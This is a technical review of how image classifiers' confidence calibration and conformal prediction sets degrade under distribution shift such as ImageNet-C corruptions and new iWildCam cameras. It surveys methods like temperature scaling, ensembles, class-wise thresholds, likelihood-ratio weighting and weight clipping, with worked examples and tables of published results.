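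Their second method fits a single temperature to all the damaged sets together and needs no test images. Salvador and colleagues report that it works about as well as the first, and that both calibrate better than comparable methods on ImageNet-C and on several natural shifts, including sketches.

Using a single temperature for both clean and noisy images worsens calibration on the clean ones. In the two-class example, fitting T to an equal mix gives about 2.9. Confidence is then 0.80 on clean images, where accuracy is 88%, and 0.74 on noisy images, where accuracy is 62%. The model becomes underconfident on clean images and remains overconfident on noisy ones.

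Pixelation and elastic transformation both belong to ImageNet-C, so a good result on that benchmark could partly reflect the resemblance between calibration and test images. Mintun and colleagues found a similar effect for training. Tomani and colleagues had also proposed, in 2021, fitting corrections to randomly altered images. Roschewitz and colleagues object that such a correction works only to the extent that the alterations capture later shifts. The results on sketches are some evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since sketches look nothing like pixelated photos.

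A harder problem is that the first method assumes two sets of images with the same mean confidence need the same temperature. This assumption could easily fail at a new wildlife camera. If a network relies on the background and confidently mistakes bobcats for raccoons, its mean confidence stays high, and the method will choose a temperature meant for mildly corrupted images.

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, had made a similar point about training on altered images, which can hardly cover everything a deployed model will meet. They change the training loss instead. Their added term rewards a high value of

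$$\text{AvU} = \frac{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}{n_{AC} + n_{AU} + n_{IC} + n_{IU}}$$

where the first letter of each subscript stands for accurate or inaccurate and the second for certain or uncertain. They report better calibration than earlier methods under corruption. However, AvU reaches 1 only if the model is certain of every correct answer and uncertain of every wrong one. That asks for more than calibration. A calibrated model that is 70% sure will be right seven times in ten, and it can't know which seven.

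### Calibration at new wildlife cameras

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested some of the same methods on iWildCam and on CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with smaller images. For iWildCam, they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s using the official WILDS split and built ensembles of five.

They report a signed version of ECE that leaves out the absolute values, so it equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence. The table reverses the sign, so a positive number means overconfidence, in percentage points. SWAG and Laplace average predictions over many versions of a network's weights. SWAG draws the weights from a distribution fitted to snapshots saved during training, while Laplace draws only last-layer weights, from a distribution centred on the trained ones.

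| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, level 5 | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | +4.5 | +21.7 | +10.4 | +14.0 |
| Dropout | −0.7 | +14.1 | +10.0 | +13.8 |
| SWAG | −4.2 | +1.2 | +8.7 | +11.7 |
| Laplace | +4.0 | +20.3 | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Ensemble | −0.3 | +7.5 | – | +1.5 |

One cell is empty because the paper's ensemble results for training cameras are nearly identical to those for new cameras, including the same accuracy of 75.2%, which is probably a mistake.

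Ensembles are also better calibrated on iWildCam. At new cameras, ensembling cut ECE from 14.0% to 1.9% and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%. Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles of dropout networks, SWAG networks and others. All six kinds of ensemble had an ECE between 1.4% and 4.6% at new cameras, while no other method got below 5.3%. The differences among the ensembles are too small to matter, given that the test has only 48 cameras and the repeated runs share most of their networks.

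The other methods rank differently on corrupted images and on iWildCam. SWAG had the lowest ECE at level 5 on CIFAR-10-C (1.8%), but its ECE was 11.7% at new cameras in iWildCam. Laplace's ECE was 20.3% on the former and 5.3% on the latter. Dropout came second on ImageNet-C in 2019 but barely helped on iWildCam. Across the 15 methods in both tests, the rank correlation between the two sets of ECEs is about 0.4. Some of the difference in ranking may come from the set-up, since the networks differ and several methods covered only the last layer on iWildCam.

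Calibration before the shift explains much of the rest of the results. SWAG was underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 photos, so heavy corruption brought its confidence roughly into line with its accuracy, as happened with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. On iWildCam, SWAG was already overconfident at the training cameras, so it had no underconfidence to offset the effect of the shift.

With standard training, overconfidence also grew more under level 5 corruption (17 points above clean photos) than on new cameras (less than 4 points above the training cameras). Most of the overconfidence on iWildCam was therefore already present on photos from the training cameras. Seligmann and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, but a temperature fitted on those photos would probably have removed most of this overconfidence. On heavily corrupted photos, however, a temperature fitted on clean photos leaves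 most of the calibration error.

Some natural shifts harm calibration more. On FMoW, a WILDS dataset of satellite images whose test images come from later years, standard training gave an ECE of 35.3%, and the ensemble still had 12.8%. In the region with the lowest accuracy, the ensemble's ECE was 27.1%. Calibration may be similarly poor on individual cameras in iWildCam without much effect on the overall ECE.

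Laplace also did badly on FMoW, with an ECE of 44.9% and much lower accuracy than standard training. *Laplace Redux* (2021) had reported better results, which Seligmann and colleagues attribute to that paper's use of networks already trained on the task. For single-network methods, a good result on one natural shift is therefore only weak evidence that the method will do well on another.

Ensembles brought no benefit in one setting, where Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a pretrained language model to classify text and averaged them. They suspect the copies started so close together that training led them all to much the same solution. Since many image classifiers are now fine-tuned transformers too, it was unclear whether ensembles would keep their advantage.

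### The 2025 study of natural shifts

In July 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues studied calibration on shifted images without using synthetic corruptions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including iWildCam, mammograms, chest X-rays and microscope slides. Some models, in six architectures, started from random weights. Others started from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The researchers combined five training losses with ten ways of correcting confidence after training.

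Models fine-tuned from foundation models were much better calibrated, both on familiar data and under shift, whichever correction they used. A vision transformer started from DINOv2 also beat the same architecture started from random weights, so the gain comes from pretraining, not size. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that more pretraining data made no consistent difference. However, they compared larger with smaller pretraining sets, on clean ImageNet photos, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, mostly on tasks with far fewer training images.

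For single models, the most effective correction used photos of textures unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added these to the calibration set, about one for every ten images already there, labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class, and then fitted the temperature as usual. This lowered calibration error under shift across the datasets, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures.

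It is less mysterious than it sounds. Writing β for 1/T, the loss on a texture photo with K class scores is

$$\log \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_k} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k} z_k$$

which is lowest at β = 0, an infinite temperature. The losses on ordinary photos and on textures are both convex in β, so adding textures can only push the fitted temperature up. The result is a model that is less confident about everything. That helps when accuracy is about to fall and hurts when it isn't, and Roschewitz and colleagues did find worse calibration on unshifted data in several tasks.

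Some methods that had excelled on corruptions lost their lead on natural shifts. Energy-based scaling, which picks a separate temperature for each image, had given the best published results on ImageNet-C and the corrupted CIFAR images, especially when combined with density-aware calibration. But energy-based scaling already used texture photos, and ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well on natural shifts once it used the same photos. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature according to how unusual an image is for the network, helped on mammograms, made little difference on many tasks and made some results worse.

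Label smoothing again helped mainly when no correction was applied after training. Among models trained from random weights, those trained with smoothing plus a penalty on confident outputs had the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them the error was half that of standard training. After correction, no training loss consistently beat the standard one, which fits what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet-C.

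Ensembles kept their advantage, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best calibration overall. Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three models drawn at random from their pool, so the members often had different architectures or pretraining. This variety may be why these ensembles did not fail as the text classifiers had.

Fitting a temperature to each member of an ensemble before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one to the finished ensemble gave better calibration on unshifted data. A likely reason is that averaging well-calibrated members lowers confidence slightly too far for familiar images, but the lower confidence suits harder ones. Fitting a temperature after averaging undoes this reduction. Adding texture photos to an ensemble's calibration set often made calibration worse, presumably because the textures and the averaging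 together lowered confidence too much. For an ensemble, Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend plain temperature scaling of each member before averaging, without the textures.

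## How far prediction sets miss their promised coverage

Split conformal prediction is the usual way to build prediction sets, such as "deer or cattle" for a blurred photo. Unlike temperature scaling, it comes with a proof that the sets contain the true label as often as promised. The proof assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. ImageNet-C breaks this assumption by corrupting the test images, and iWildCam breaks it by taking them from new cameras.

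### Split conformal prediction step by step

The method needs a trained classifier and n labelled calibration images that the classifier was not trained on. It also needs a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly. The simplest score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y.

The researcher calculates the true label's score for each calibration photo and sorts the n results. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

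$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new photo then gets every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le q\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration photos have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target coverage is 80%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. A label scores 0.70 or less when its probability is at least 0.30, so the set includes every such label. A photo whose labels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 gets a set of two labels, while a photo with four labels at 0.25 each gets an empty set.

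### The guarantee and exchangeability

If no two scores are equal, the method guarantees

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

To prove this, we rank the new photo's true-label score together with the nine calibration scores. If the ten photos are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the eight lowest, so the probability is 8/10. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for this to hold. A poor classifier also reaches 80%, but it needs larger sets.

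Photos drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. Photos from a single collection split at random into calibration and test sets are also exchangeable, even if the collection contains many bursts of near-identical photos. Photos from a new camera or with added noise are not exchangeable with the original photos.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. With nine photos per set, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 300 photos and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 1.7 points.

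Suppose noise reduces the true label's probability on the nine photos to 40% of its clean value. The clean probabilities were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. After the noise, the four largest are 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32, and the other five are below the 0.30 needed for inclusion. Only four of the nine sets still contain the true label, compared with eight before. Recalibrating on the noisy photos would raise the threshold to 0.88, which would include every label with a probability of at least 0.12. A set could then hold up to eight labels, compared with at most three under the old threshold.

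### Coverage on the two benchmarks

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) measured how far coverage missed its target on both benchmarks before trying to correct it. They used the simplest score and a 90% target. For ImageNet-C, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, set the threshold on 300 clean photos and tested on 30,000 corrupted ones, none of which were copies of those 300. For iWildCam, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it on 10,000 photos from new cameras. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

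The last two columns show the same method with its threshold set using labelled photos from the shifted data. Such labels are usually missing in practice, so these columns are a reference point.

| Test photos | Coverage, original threshold | Labels per set | Coverage, threshold from shifted photos | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, level 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 89.8% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, level 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 89.9% | 80.1 |
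| ImageNet-C, level 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 89.7% | 338.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 79.6% | 24.4 | 90.0% | 51.6 |

Even the mildest corruptions lower coverage by 11 points. From level 1 to level 5, coverage falls by another 49 points, while the sets hardly grow. This is likely with a fixed probability threshold p, because at most 1/p labels can reach it, and few do when corruption spreads the probability over many labels. Someone who sees three labels beside a badly corrupted photo therefore can't tell from the size of the set that the true label is probably missing.

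Coverage again varied widely between corruption types. At level 5, it was between 6.5% and 8.3% for the three kinds of noise, 9.6% for reduced contrast, 50.9% for JPEG compression and 78.0% for brightness. For this network, coverage under elastic transformation fell from 83.5% at level 1 to 73.4% at level 3 and 30.3% at level 5, although the PSNR values for this corruption suggest that the damage is worst at the low levels.

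The iWildCam figure should be read with more caution. The calibration photos seem to have come from validation cameras, which were also absent from the network's training. If the researchers split the cameras at random, as in WILDS, the ten-point miss depends partly on that split, and another split might have given coverage above 90%. Coverage would probably fall below 90% more consistently if the threshold were set on photos from the training cameras, because the network does better on those cameras.

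### Why correct coverage can be useless

The reference columns reach 90% coverage, but their sets average 339 labels per photo at level 5. For sets to be that large on average, the probability threshold for including a label must have been below 0.003 for at least some corruption types, and even then about a tenth of true labels fell below the threshold. A set of 339 labels still rules out two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, but it is longer than most people would want to read.

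Prediction sets can reach their promised coverage without being informative. A program could list all 1,000 labels for a random 90% of photos and none for the rest. Its coverage would be 90% under any shift, but its sets would contain no information about the photos.

On iWildCam, a prediction set with 52 of the 182 labels is also long for an ecologist to check. A fixed list of the ten most common classes, which needs no classifier, would contain the correct label for more than two-thirds of the photos in the dataset.

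These sizes depend on the network as well as the damage. Correia and Louizos kept the classifier and the score fixed, so their reference sets show what these two ResNet-50s could do with the right threshold. A classifier that remained accurate on damaged photos would need far fewer labels per set. The large sets are still useful for showing that the classifier can no longer narrow down the label much, which the short sets made with the old threshold hide.

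### Other networks and other scores

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested two ResNets and four vision transformers with three scores. Two of the transformers (ViT) were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and two (DeiT) were trained only on the standard training set. Kasa and Taylor set each threshold on half of the ImageNet validation photos, with a 90% coverage target, and kept it for four of ImageNet-C's corruption types: Gaussian noise, motion blur, brightness and contrast.

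Besides the simplest score, they used the score from adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds up the probabilities from the most probable label down to the label in question. For a photo with probabilities of 0.665 for deer, 0.245 for cattle and 0.090 for dog, the APS scores are 0.665, 0.910 and 1. A regularised version (RAPS) adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, which keeps the sets from growing very large.

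The table gives coverage under motion blur, averaged over the five levels, with the mean number of labels in brackets.

| Network | Accuracy | Simplest score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 52.8% (3.1) | 86.4% (117.8) | 54.3% (4.5) |
| ResNet-152 | 45.2% | 60.9% (2.5) | 87.3% (80.9) | 62.4% (3.7) |
| DeiT, small | 55.3% | 66.4% (1.8) | 93.3% (253.4) | 74.6% (4.3) |
| DeiT, base | 63.0% | 70.6% (1.3) | 89.7% (43.3) | 77.7% (2.7) |
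| ViT, base | 66.6% | 71.8% (1.2) | 89.4% (27.1) | 80.1% (2.6) |

APS loses much less coverage because its prediction sets grow when damage flattens the probabilities. More labels fit under its fixed running total, whereas fewer reach the fixed probability that the other method requires of each label. In the extreme case of 1,000 labels at 0.001 each, a cutoff of 0.30 admits none of them, and an APS threshold of 0.95 admits 950.

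APS produces much larger sets, even without any shift. On clean photos, the small DeiT had 91 labels per set with APS and 1.4 with the simplest score, at the same coverage. APS can also exceed the promised coverage. With the base DeiT on low-contrast photos, it reached 98.4% coverage with 216 labels per set. Its coverage is therefore stable under shift partly because its sets include many labels that are almost never correct.

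Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found the same order on unaltered images. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which label an image by matching it to the class names, without further training for the task. Averaged over the three models and four natural shifts, the simplest score gave 69.8% coverage with 2.0 labels per set, RAPS gave 81.8% with 4.3, and APS gave 84.2% with 9.6.

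The pattern also appears between models that use the same score. On three ImageNet-C corruption types, CLIP's APS coverage fell from 90.5% at level 1 to 86.6% at level 5. SigLIP generally had the smallest sets, and its coverage fell from 88.5% to 70.0%. This is only a tendency, because on sketches all three models had about 86% coverage, with 27, 14 and 9 labels per set.

Kasa and Taylor found that more accurate networks kept little or no more of their coverage on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photos gathered by ImageNet's own procedure. Their six networks were between 63% and 74% accurate, but with the simplest score all had coverage between 80.5% and 81.5%. This is probably because calibration gives every network 90% coverage on clean photos, so a more accurate network starts with smaller sets and has no extra margin to absorb the shift.

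Under heavy corruption, coverage differed between networks. At level 5 of the contrast corruption, coverage with the simplest score ranged from 6.6% for ResNet-152 to 63.3% for the small DeiT. Across the four corruption types, coverage generally rose with accuracy. But no network reached 90% with this score on any of the four types at level 1.

Training a network to produce small sets did not improve coverage under shift either. Kasa and Taylor tried conformal training, which simulates the calibration step during training and penalises large sets. With a 99% target, it cut the average set size on clean photos from 32.2 labels to 29.9. On ImageNet-V2, coverage was 97% with or without it.

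### Sets taken straight from the probabilities

A simpler method uses the classifier's probabilities without calibration. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, add labels from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 95%. The deer photo gets all three labels, because the first two total only 0.91. This method resembles APS with the threshold fixed at 0.95 in advance. It has no coverage guarantee, so an overconfident classifier produces sets that leave out the correct label too often.

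They applied the rule to the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues collected for their benchmark, including those on ImageNet-C. Across their regression and classification tasks, some methods reached the target coverage on data like the training data, but coverage dropped under shift.

All seven methods had at least 95% coverage on handwritten digits rotated by 15 degrees, and all lost coverage as the rotation increased. Variational inference on the whole network kept the most coverage but produced larger sets. When the digits were shifted sideways instead, the size of its sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the shift. A rise in set size can therefore reveal a shift without labels, at least for this method on simple images. But with the fixed bar in Correia and Louizos's test, average set size gave almost no such signal between levels 3 and 5.

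### Coverage class by class

The overall figure is a weighted average of the coverage in each class:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = k)$$

where π with subscript k is the share of test photos in class k. A rare class has a small share, so its misses barely lower the total, even without any shift.

Kasa and Taylor saw this on PlantNet-300K, a collection of plant photos in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. Overall coverage was 90%, as promised, but the average of each species' coverage was between 46% and 74%, depending on the network and score. Between 43% and 74% of species had coverage below the target.

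The count of species below target exaggerates the problem because many species have very few test photos. A species with five test photos falls below 90% if it has at least one miss, which would happen 41% of the time even if its true coverage were 90%. The average over species does not have this bias, and it is low enough to show a real failure.

Sharma and Dutta calibrated on clean ImageNet photos and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches per class. To see how much coverage would vary by chance in classes that small, they simulated 1,000 classes of that size, each with a true coverage of 90%. The worst class fell below 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations. For the real models, using APS, 10% to 12% of classes were below 70% and the worst class had 0% coverage, although overall coverage was still about 86%.

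Overall coverage stays high because the sets contain the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the top prediction is right. When the top prediction is wrong, they contain it only 65% to 75% of the time, so coverage is far below the average for a class that the model usually gets wrong. In the classes that failed, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth.

Raising the target to 99.9% increased the average size of CLIP's sets to 453 labels, and coverage in the worst class was still only 31%. Larger models did not remove the problem either. The strongest one tested, a version of SigLIP with 73% accuracy on the sketches, still had coverage below 70% in 11% of classes.

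Part of this shortfall exists even without the shift, since the worst class had coverage of about 20% on clean photos. For ImageNet-C, Sharma and Dutta report only overall coverage, because their sample of 5,000 photos was too small to measure individual classes.

The size of a prediction set can also indicate how reliable it is. On the sketches, sets with a single label contained the true label about 90% of the time or more, while sets with more than 100 labels contained it only 59% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

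### Separate thresholds for each class

The standard way to guarantee coverage for every class is to run the same procedure within each class. For example, the threshold for ocelots comes from ocelot photos alone, and a prediction set includes "ocelot" when that label's score is below the threshold. The guarantee holds for ocelots if new ocelot photos are exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold.

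Guaranteeing at least 90% coverage for every class also protects against label shift, because any mixture of the classes then has at least 90% coverage too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that this makes the sets larger when the class frequencies have not changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the sets become very large unless every class has many calibration examples.

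The corresponding guarantee for covariate shift would be 90% coverage for every possible image. Coverage would then hold however the mix of images changed, but no method can guarantee this and still give useful prediction sets without further assumptions about the data.

For ResNet-152 on PlantNet-300K with the simplest score, setting a separate threshold for each class raised the average prediction set size from 1.5 labels to 12.7, and 43% of species still had coverage below 90%. With APS, only 2% of species were below 90%, but the sets averaged 644 labels.

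When the appearance of images shifts, class thresholds set on clean photos may no longer suit the classes. Sharma and Dutta found almost no relation between these thresholds and the ones that the sketches required (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). CLIP's average set grew from 27 labels to 45, but the worst class still had no coverage. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on clean photos also barely predicted its coverage on sketches (correlations of 0.06 to 0.19).

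Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable case in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They tested CLIP on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03, which is weaker than the mildest noise in CIFAR-10-C. With one threshold shared by all classes, coverage was 83.8% overall and 38.7% for the worst class. Using a separate threshold for each class, set on clean images, raised the worst class's coverage to 66.9% and increased the average set size only from 2.6 labels to 3.6. Weak noise probably affects the classes in similar ways, while a sketch can remove the colour that identifies one class and leave another class intact.

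In their test of a move from sketches to photographs, class thresholds raised coverage for the worst class from 45.6% to 61.7%. But average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets nearly tripled in size.

### How many labels would be enough

Unlabelled photos from the new source are not, in general, enough to determine the class thresholds. Han and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that look identical without labels. For example, suppose a new wildlife camera takes some clear photos and some dark ones, and the classifier gives "tapir" a low probability on every dark photo. In one situation, all the tapirs are in the clear photos. In the other, many of the dark photos also show tapirs, and the remaining dark photos show something else.

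The images are the same in both situations, so any method without labels must produce the same sets. To cover tapirs in the second situation, it has to add "tapir" to the sets for many dark photos, which is unnecessary in the first. More unlabelled photos cannot help, because the situations differ only in the missing labels. The proof allows any kind of shift, but unlabelled photos can be enough if someone knows how the old and new data are related, for example that only the class frequencies changed.

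The number of labelled photos needed depends on how strong the coverage guarantee should be. At a 90% target, ordinary per-class thresholds require at least nine labelled photos per class. With fewer, the threshold's rank k exceeds the number of scores, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to include that class in every set.

Ten photos per class are enough to set a threshold for each class, but not enough to ensure adequate coverage in every class. The threshold is then the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that it gives less than 50% coverage is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. With 1,000 classes, about one can be expected to fall below 50%. Sharma and Dutta's results are consistent with this. Coverage in their worst class was 41% to 46% with ten labelled sketches per class, and 50% to 55% with 15.

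Han and colleagues ask for more, namely that all K classes reach the target together with probability 1 − δ. Their procedure allows each class a failure probability of δ/(2K). If the threshold is the highest of m scores, it is too low with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so a usable threshold requires

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\bigl(\delta/(2K)\bigr)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, this guarantee requires 85 labelled photos for each of iWildCam's 182 classes, or 15,470 in total, and 101 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each corrupted set in ImageNet-C has only 50 photos per class, which is too few even if all of them were used for calibration.

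Meeting these minimums only makes the thresholds finite. In a test with 60 classes of human movement, the minimum was 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. To bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to (log K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels.

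Rare species make collection even harder. If one photo in 10,000 shows a certain cat species, finding 85 photos of it means going through about 850,000.

### Coverage at a single camera

Coverage can vary between cameras, as it does between classes. Correia and Louizos's 79.6% for iWildCam is an average over all the test photos, so it would be about the same whether every camera had about 80% coverage or cameras with two-thirds of the photos had 95% and the rest had 49%. The second case is worse for an ecologist working at a site with low coverage, and more labelled photos from the other cameras might not reveal it.

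At a 90% target, a separate threshold for each camera would require at least nine labelled photos from that camera. With exactly nine, coverage at the camera would average 90%, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. The photos would also have to come from different days and seasons, not from a single burst.

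## Methods for restoring coverage

Rerunning the calibration step on enough labelled photos from a new source can restore coverage. Most methods for shifted data are designed to avoid that labelling. Some need a batch of unlabelled photos from the new source, others a limit on how far the scores can move, and others labelled photos from many earlier cameras.

Nearly all of these methods change only the threshold, not the classifier, which limits what they can achieve. For a given classifier, score and collection of test photos, the threshold that gives 90% coverage also determines the average set size. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos needed an average of 339 labels per photo at ImageNet-C's level 5, even when they calibrated on labelled corrupted photos. A method without those labels can at best find the same thresholds, which would make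 its sets just as large.

### Weighting calibration photos by the likelihood ratio

Suppose the images change in frequency but the right label for each image stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, then counts some calibration photos more than others. Each photo x gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where p is the density of images in the old source and q is the density in the new one. A photo of a kind that is three times as common at the new camera counts three times. The threshold is the smallest t for which

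$$\frac{\sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le t]}{\sum_{i} w(x_i)} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

where s with subscript i is the true label's score on calibration photo i. (The version with an exact guarantee also adds the new photo's own weight to the lower sum.) The method needs unlabelled photos from the new source to estimate the ratio.

Suppose the nine calibration scores from the previous section (0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90) are used with a coverage target of 80%. The three highest scores belong to night photos, and the new camera takes two-thirds of its photos at night. Night photos make up one-third of the calibration set, so each gets a weight of 2, and each day photo gets 0.5. Photos with scores up to 0.70 have 7 of the total weight of 9, or 78%, just short of the target. The threshold therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.90, and a label needs a probability of only 0.10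 to enter the prediction set, down from 0.30.

Unequal weights make the threshold noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 81/13.5 = 6, so the threshold from the nine weighted photos is about as noisy as one from six equally weighted photos.

The method fails more fundamentally on ImageNet-C because it can only reweight photos in the calibration set, and a set of clean photos contains none with heavy noise. The density q is practically zero at every clean photo, so the correct weights are practically zero too. The clean and noisy images also overlap too little for the ratio to be learned from them.

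Correia and Louizos tried to avoid this problem by comparing the network's class probabilities instead of the images, since a blurred photo and an ambiguous clean one can produce similar probabilities. They also estimated the ratio in steps, through a series of mixtures of old and new data. Coverage rose from 30% to 48% at level 5, but only from 79.6% to 80.3% on iWildCam. Using the probabilities also weakens the justification for the method. Noisy photos to which the network assigns a 0.6 probability of "deer" may show deer less often than clean photos with the same probability, and no weighting of the clean photos corrects for that.

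Label shift breaks the assumption in another way. If a dark shape is usually a tapir at the old cameras and usually a peccary at the new one, weighting can give the calibration set the right share of dark photos, but most of those photos will still show tapirs. Under pure label shift, the correct weight is the ratio of the class frequencies, q(y)/p(y). Researchers can estimate this ratio from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled photos, but only if each class looks the same as before. A new wildlife camera changes both the look of the photos and the mix of species, so neither ratio is quite right.

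### Clipping the weights

Even when the two sources overlap, a few very large weights can make the threshold unreliable. Suppose one kind of photo makes up 0.01% of the old source and about 5% of the new one, while the other kinds keep their relative frequencies. Each photo of the rare kind gets a weight of about 500, and every other photo gets about 0.95. A calibration set of 100 photos has a 1% chance of including a rare one. If it does, that photo carries 84% of the total weight. With an 80% target, the threshold can then be no higher than that photo's score, however low it is.

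Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cap every weight at a limit B. With B = 10, the rare photo in this example would carry about 10% of the weight. Clipping introduces a bias, because the calibration set no longer represents the rare photos fully. The size of the bias is

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\max(w(X) - B,\, 0)\bigr] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\min(w(X), B)\bigr]$$

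and the remedy is to raise the coverage target by this amount, plus a small allowance for estimation error. In the example, the bias is 4.9 percentage points, so the target would rise from 80% to about 85%. The second form of the equation is useful because it needs only the average of the clipped weights over old photos, which is easy to estimate.

They apply the cap while learning the weights, not afterwards, by considering only weights between 0 and B. The procedure takes half the average squared weight of the old photos, subtracts the average weight of the new ones, and looks for the weights that make the result smallest. Raising the weights of new photos lowers the result, and only the weights of old photos counteract this. Without the cap, the procedure could therefore make the weight of the rare kind arbitrarily large if that kind appeared among the new photos but not the old ones.

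In the iWildCam test, each trial drew 20 training locations and 20 new ones. Wang and Goel discarded the labels of half the photos from the new locations and used those photos to learn the weights, then measured coverage on the other half. Over 30 trials with an 80% target, the unweighted method's average coverage was well below 80%. Ordinary weighting, clipped weighting and a competing method based on quantile regression all averaged close to 80%. Coverage varied least with clipped weighting, so a single trial was less likely to be far from the target. Setting the cap B too loosely, at 40 or 80, removed the benefit, and coverage fell clearly below 80%.

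Ordinary weighting did much better here than in the test by Correia and Louizos, possibly because Wang and Goel learned the weights from the features of a pretrained image network, which describe the scene more fully than class probabilities do. The calibration photos seem to have come from locations used to train the classifier, which may explain part of the unweighted method's shortfall. The comparison includes coverage but not the size of the prediction sets.

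Clipping does not solve the lack of overlap in ImageNet-C. If every clean photo has a correct weight of zero, the bias is 1 whatever the cap, so the target coverage must rise by 100 percentage points, which amounts to listing every label. The coverage guarantee also still assumes pure covariate shift, which iWildCam does not satisfy.

### Widening sets by the network's own entropy

A simpler approach is to lengthen the sets when the network becomes less sure of itself. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measure this with the entropy of its probabilities,

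$$h(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one label has all the probability and about 0.69 when two labels share it equally. For a 90% coverage target, they find the value u that 90% of the new photos' entropies do not exceed. A label enters the set if its probability, multiplied by u or by u², reaches the original cutoff. Values of u below 1 count as 1, so the sets never shrink.

Suppose the original cutoff is a probability of 0.30 and u is 2. Dividing the cutoff by u lowers it to 0.15, and dividing it by u² lowers it to 0.075. In a comparison of u with the correction that each shifted dataset needed, a power of u between 1 and 2 suited mild and moderate shifts. That comparison used the labels of the shifted photos, so the choice of the square relies partly on hindsight.

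They also combined the scaling with test-time adaptation, which makes small updates to the network on incoming unlabelled photos to lower the entropy of its predictions. Only this approach, of those described here, can overcome the limit on set size, because it changes the classifier. The table gives coverage on ImageNet-C for a 90% target, with scaling by u².

| Corruption type | Scaling only, levels 1, 3 and 5 | Scaling and adaptation, levels 1, 3 and 5 |
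|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 92%, 80%, 38% | 93%, 92%, 84% |
| Motion blur | 94%, 86%, 68% | 93%, 92%, 89% |
| Brightness | 94%, 94%, 92% | 93%, 93%, 93% |
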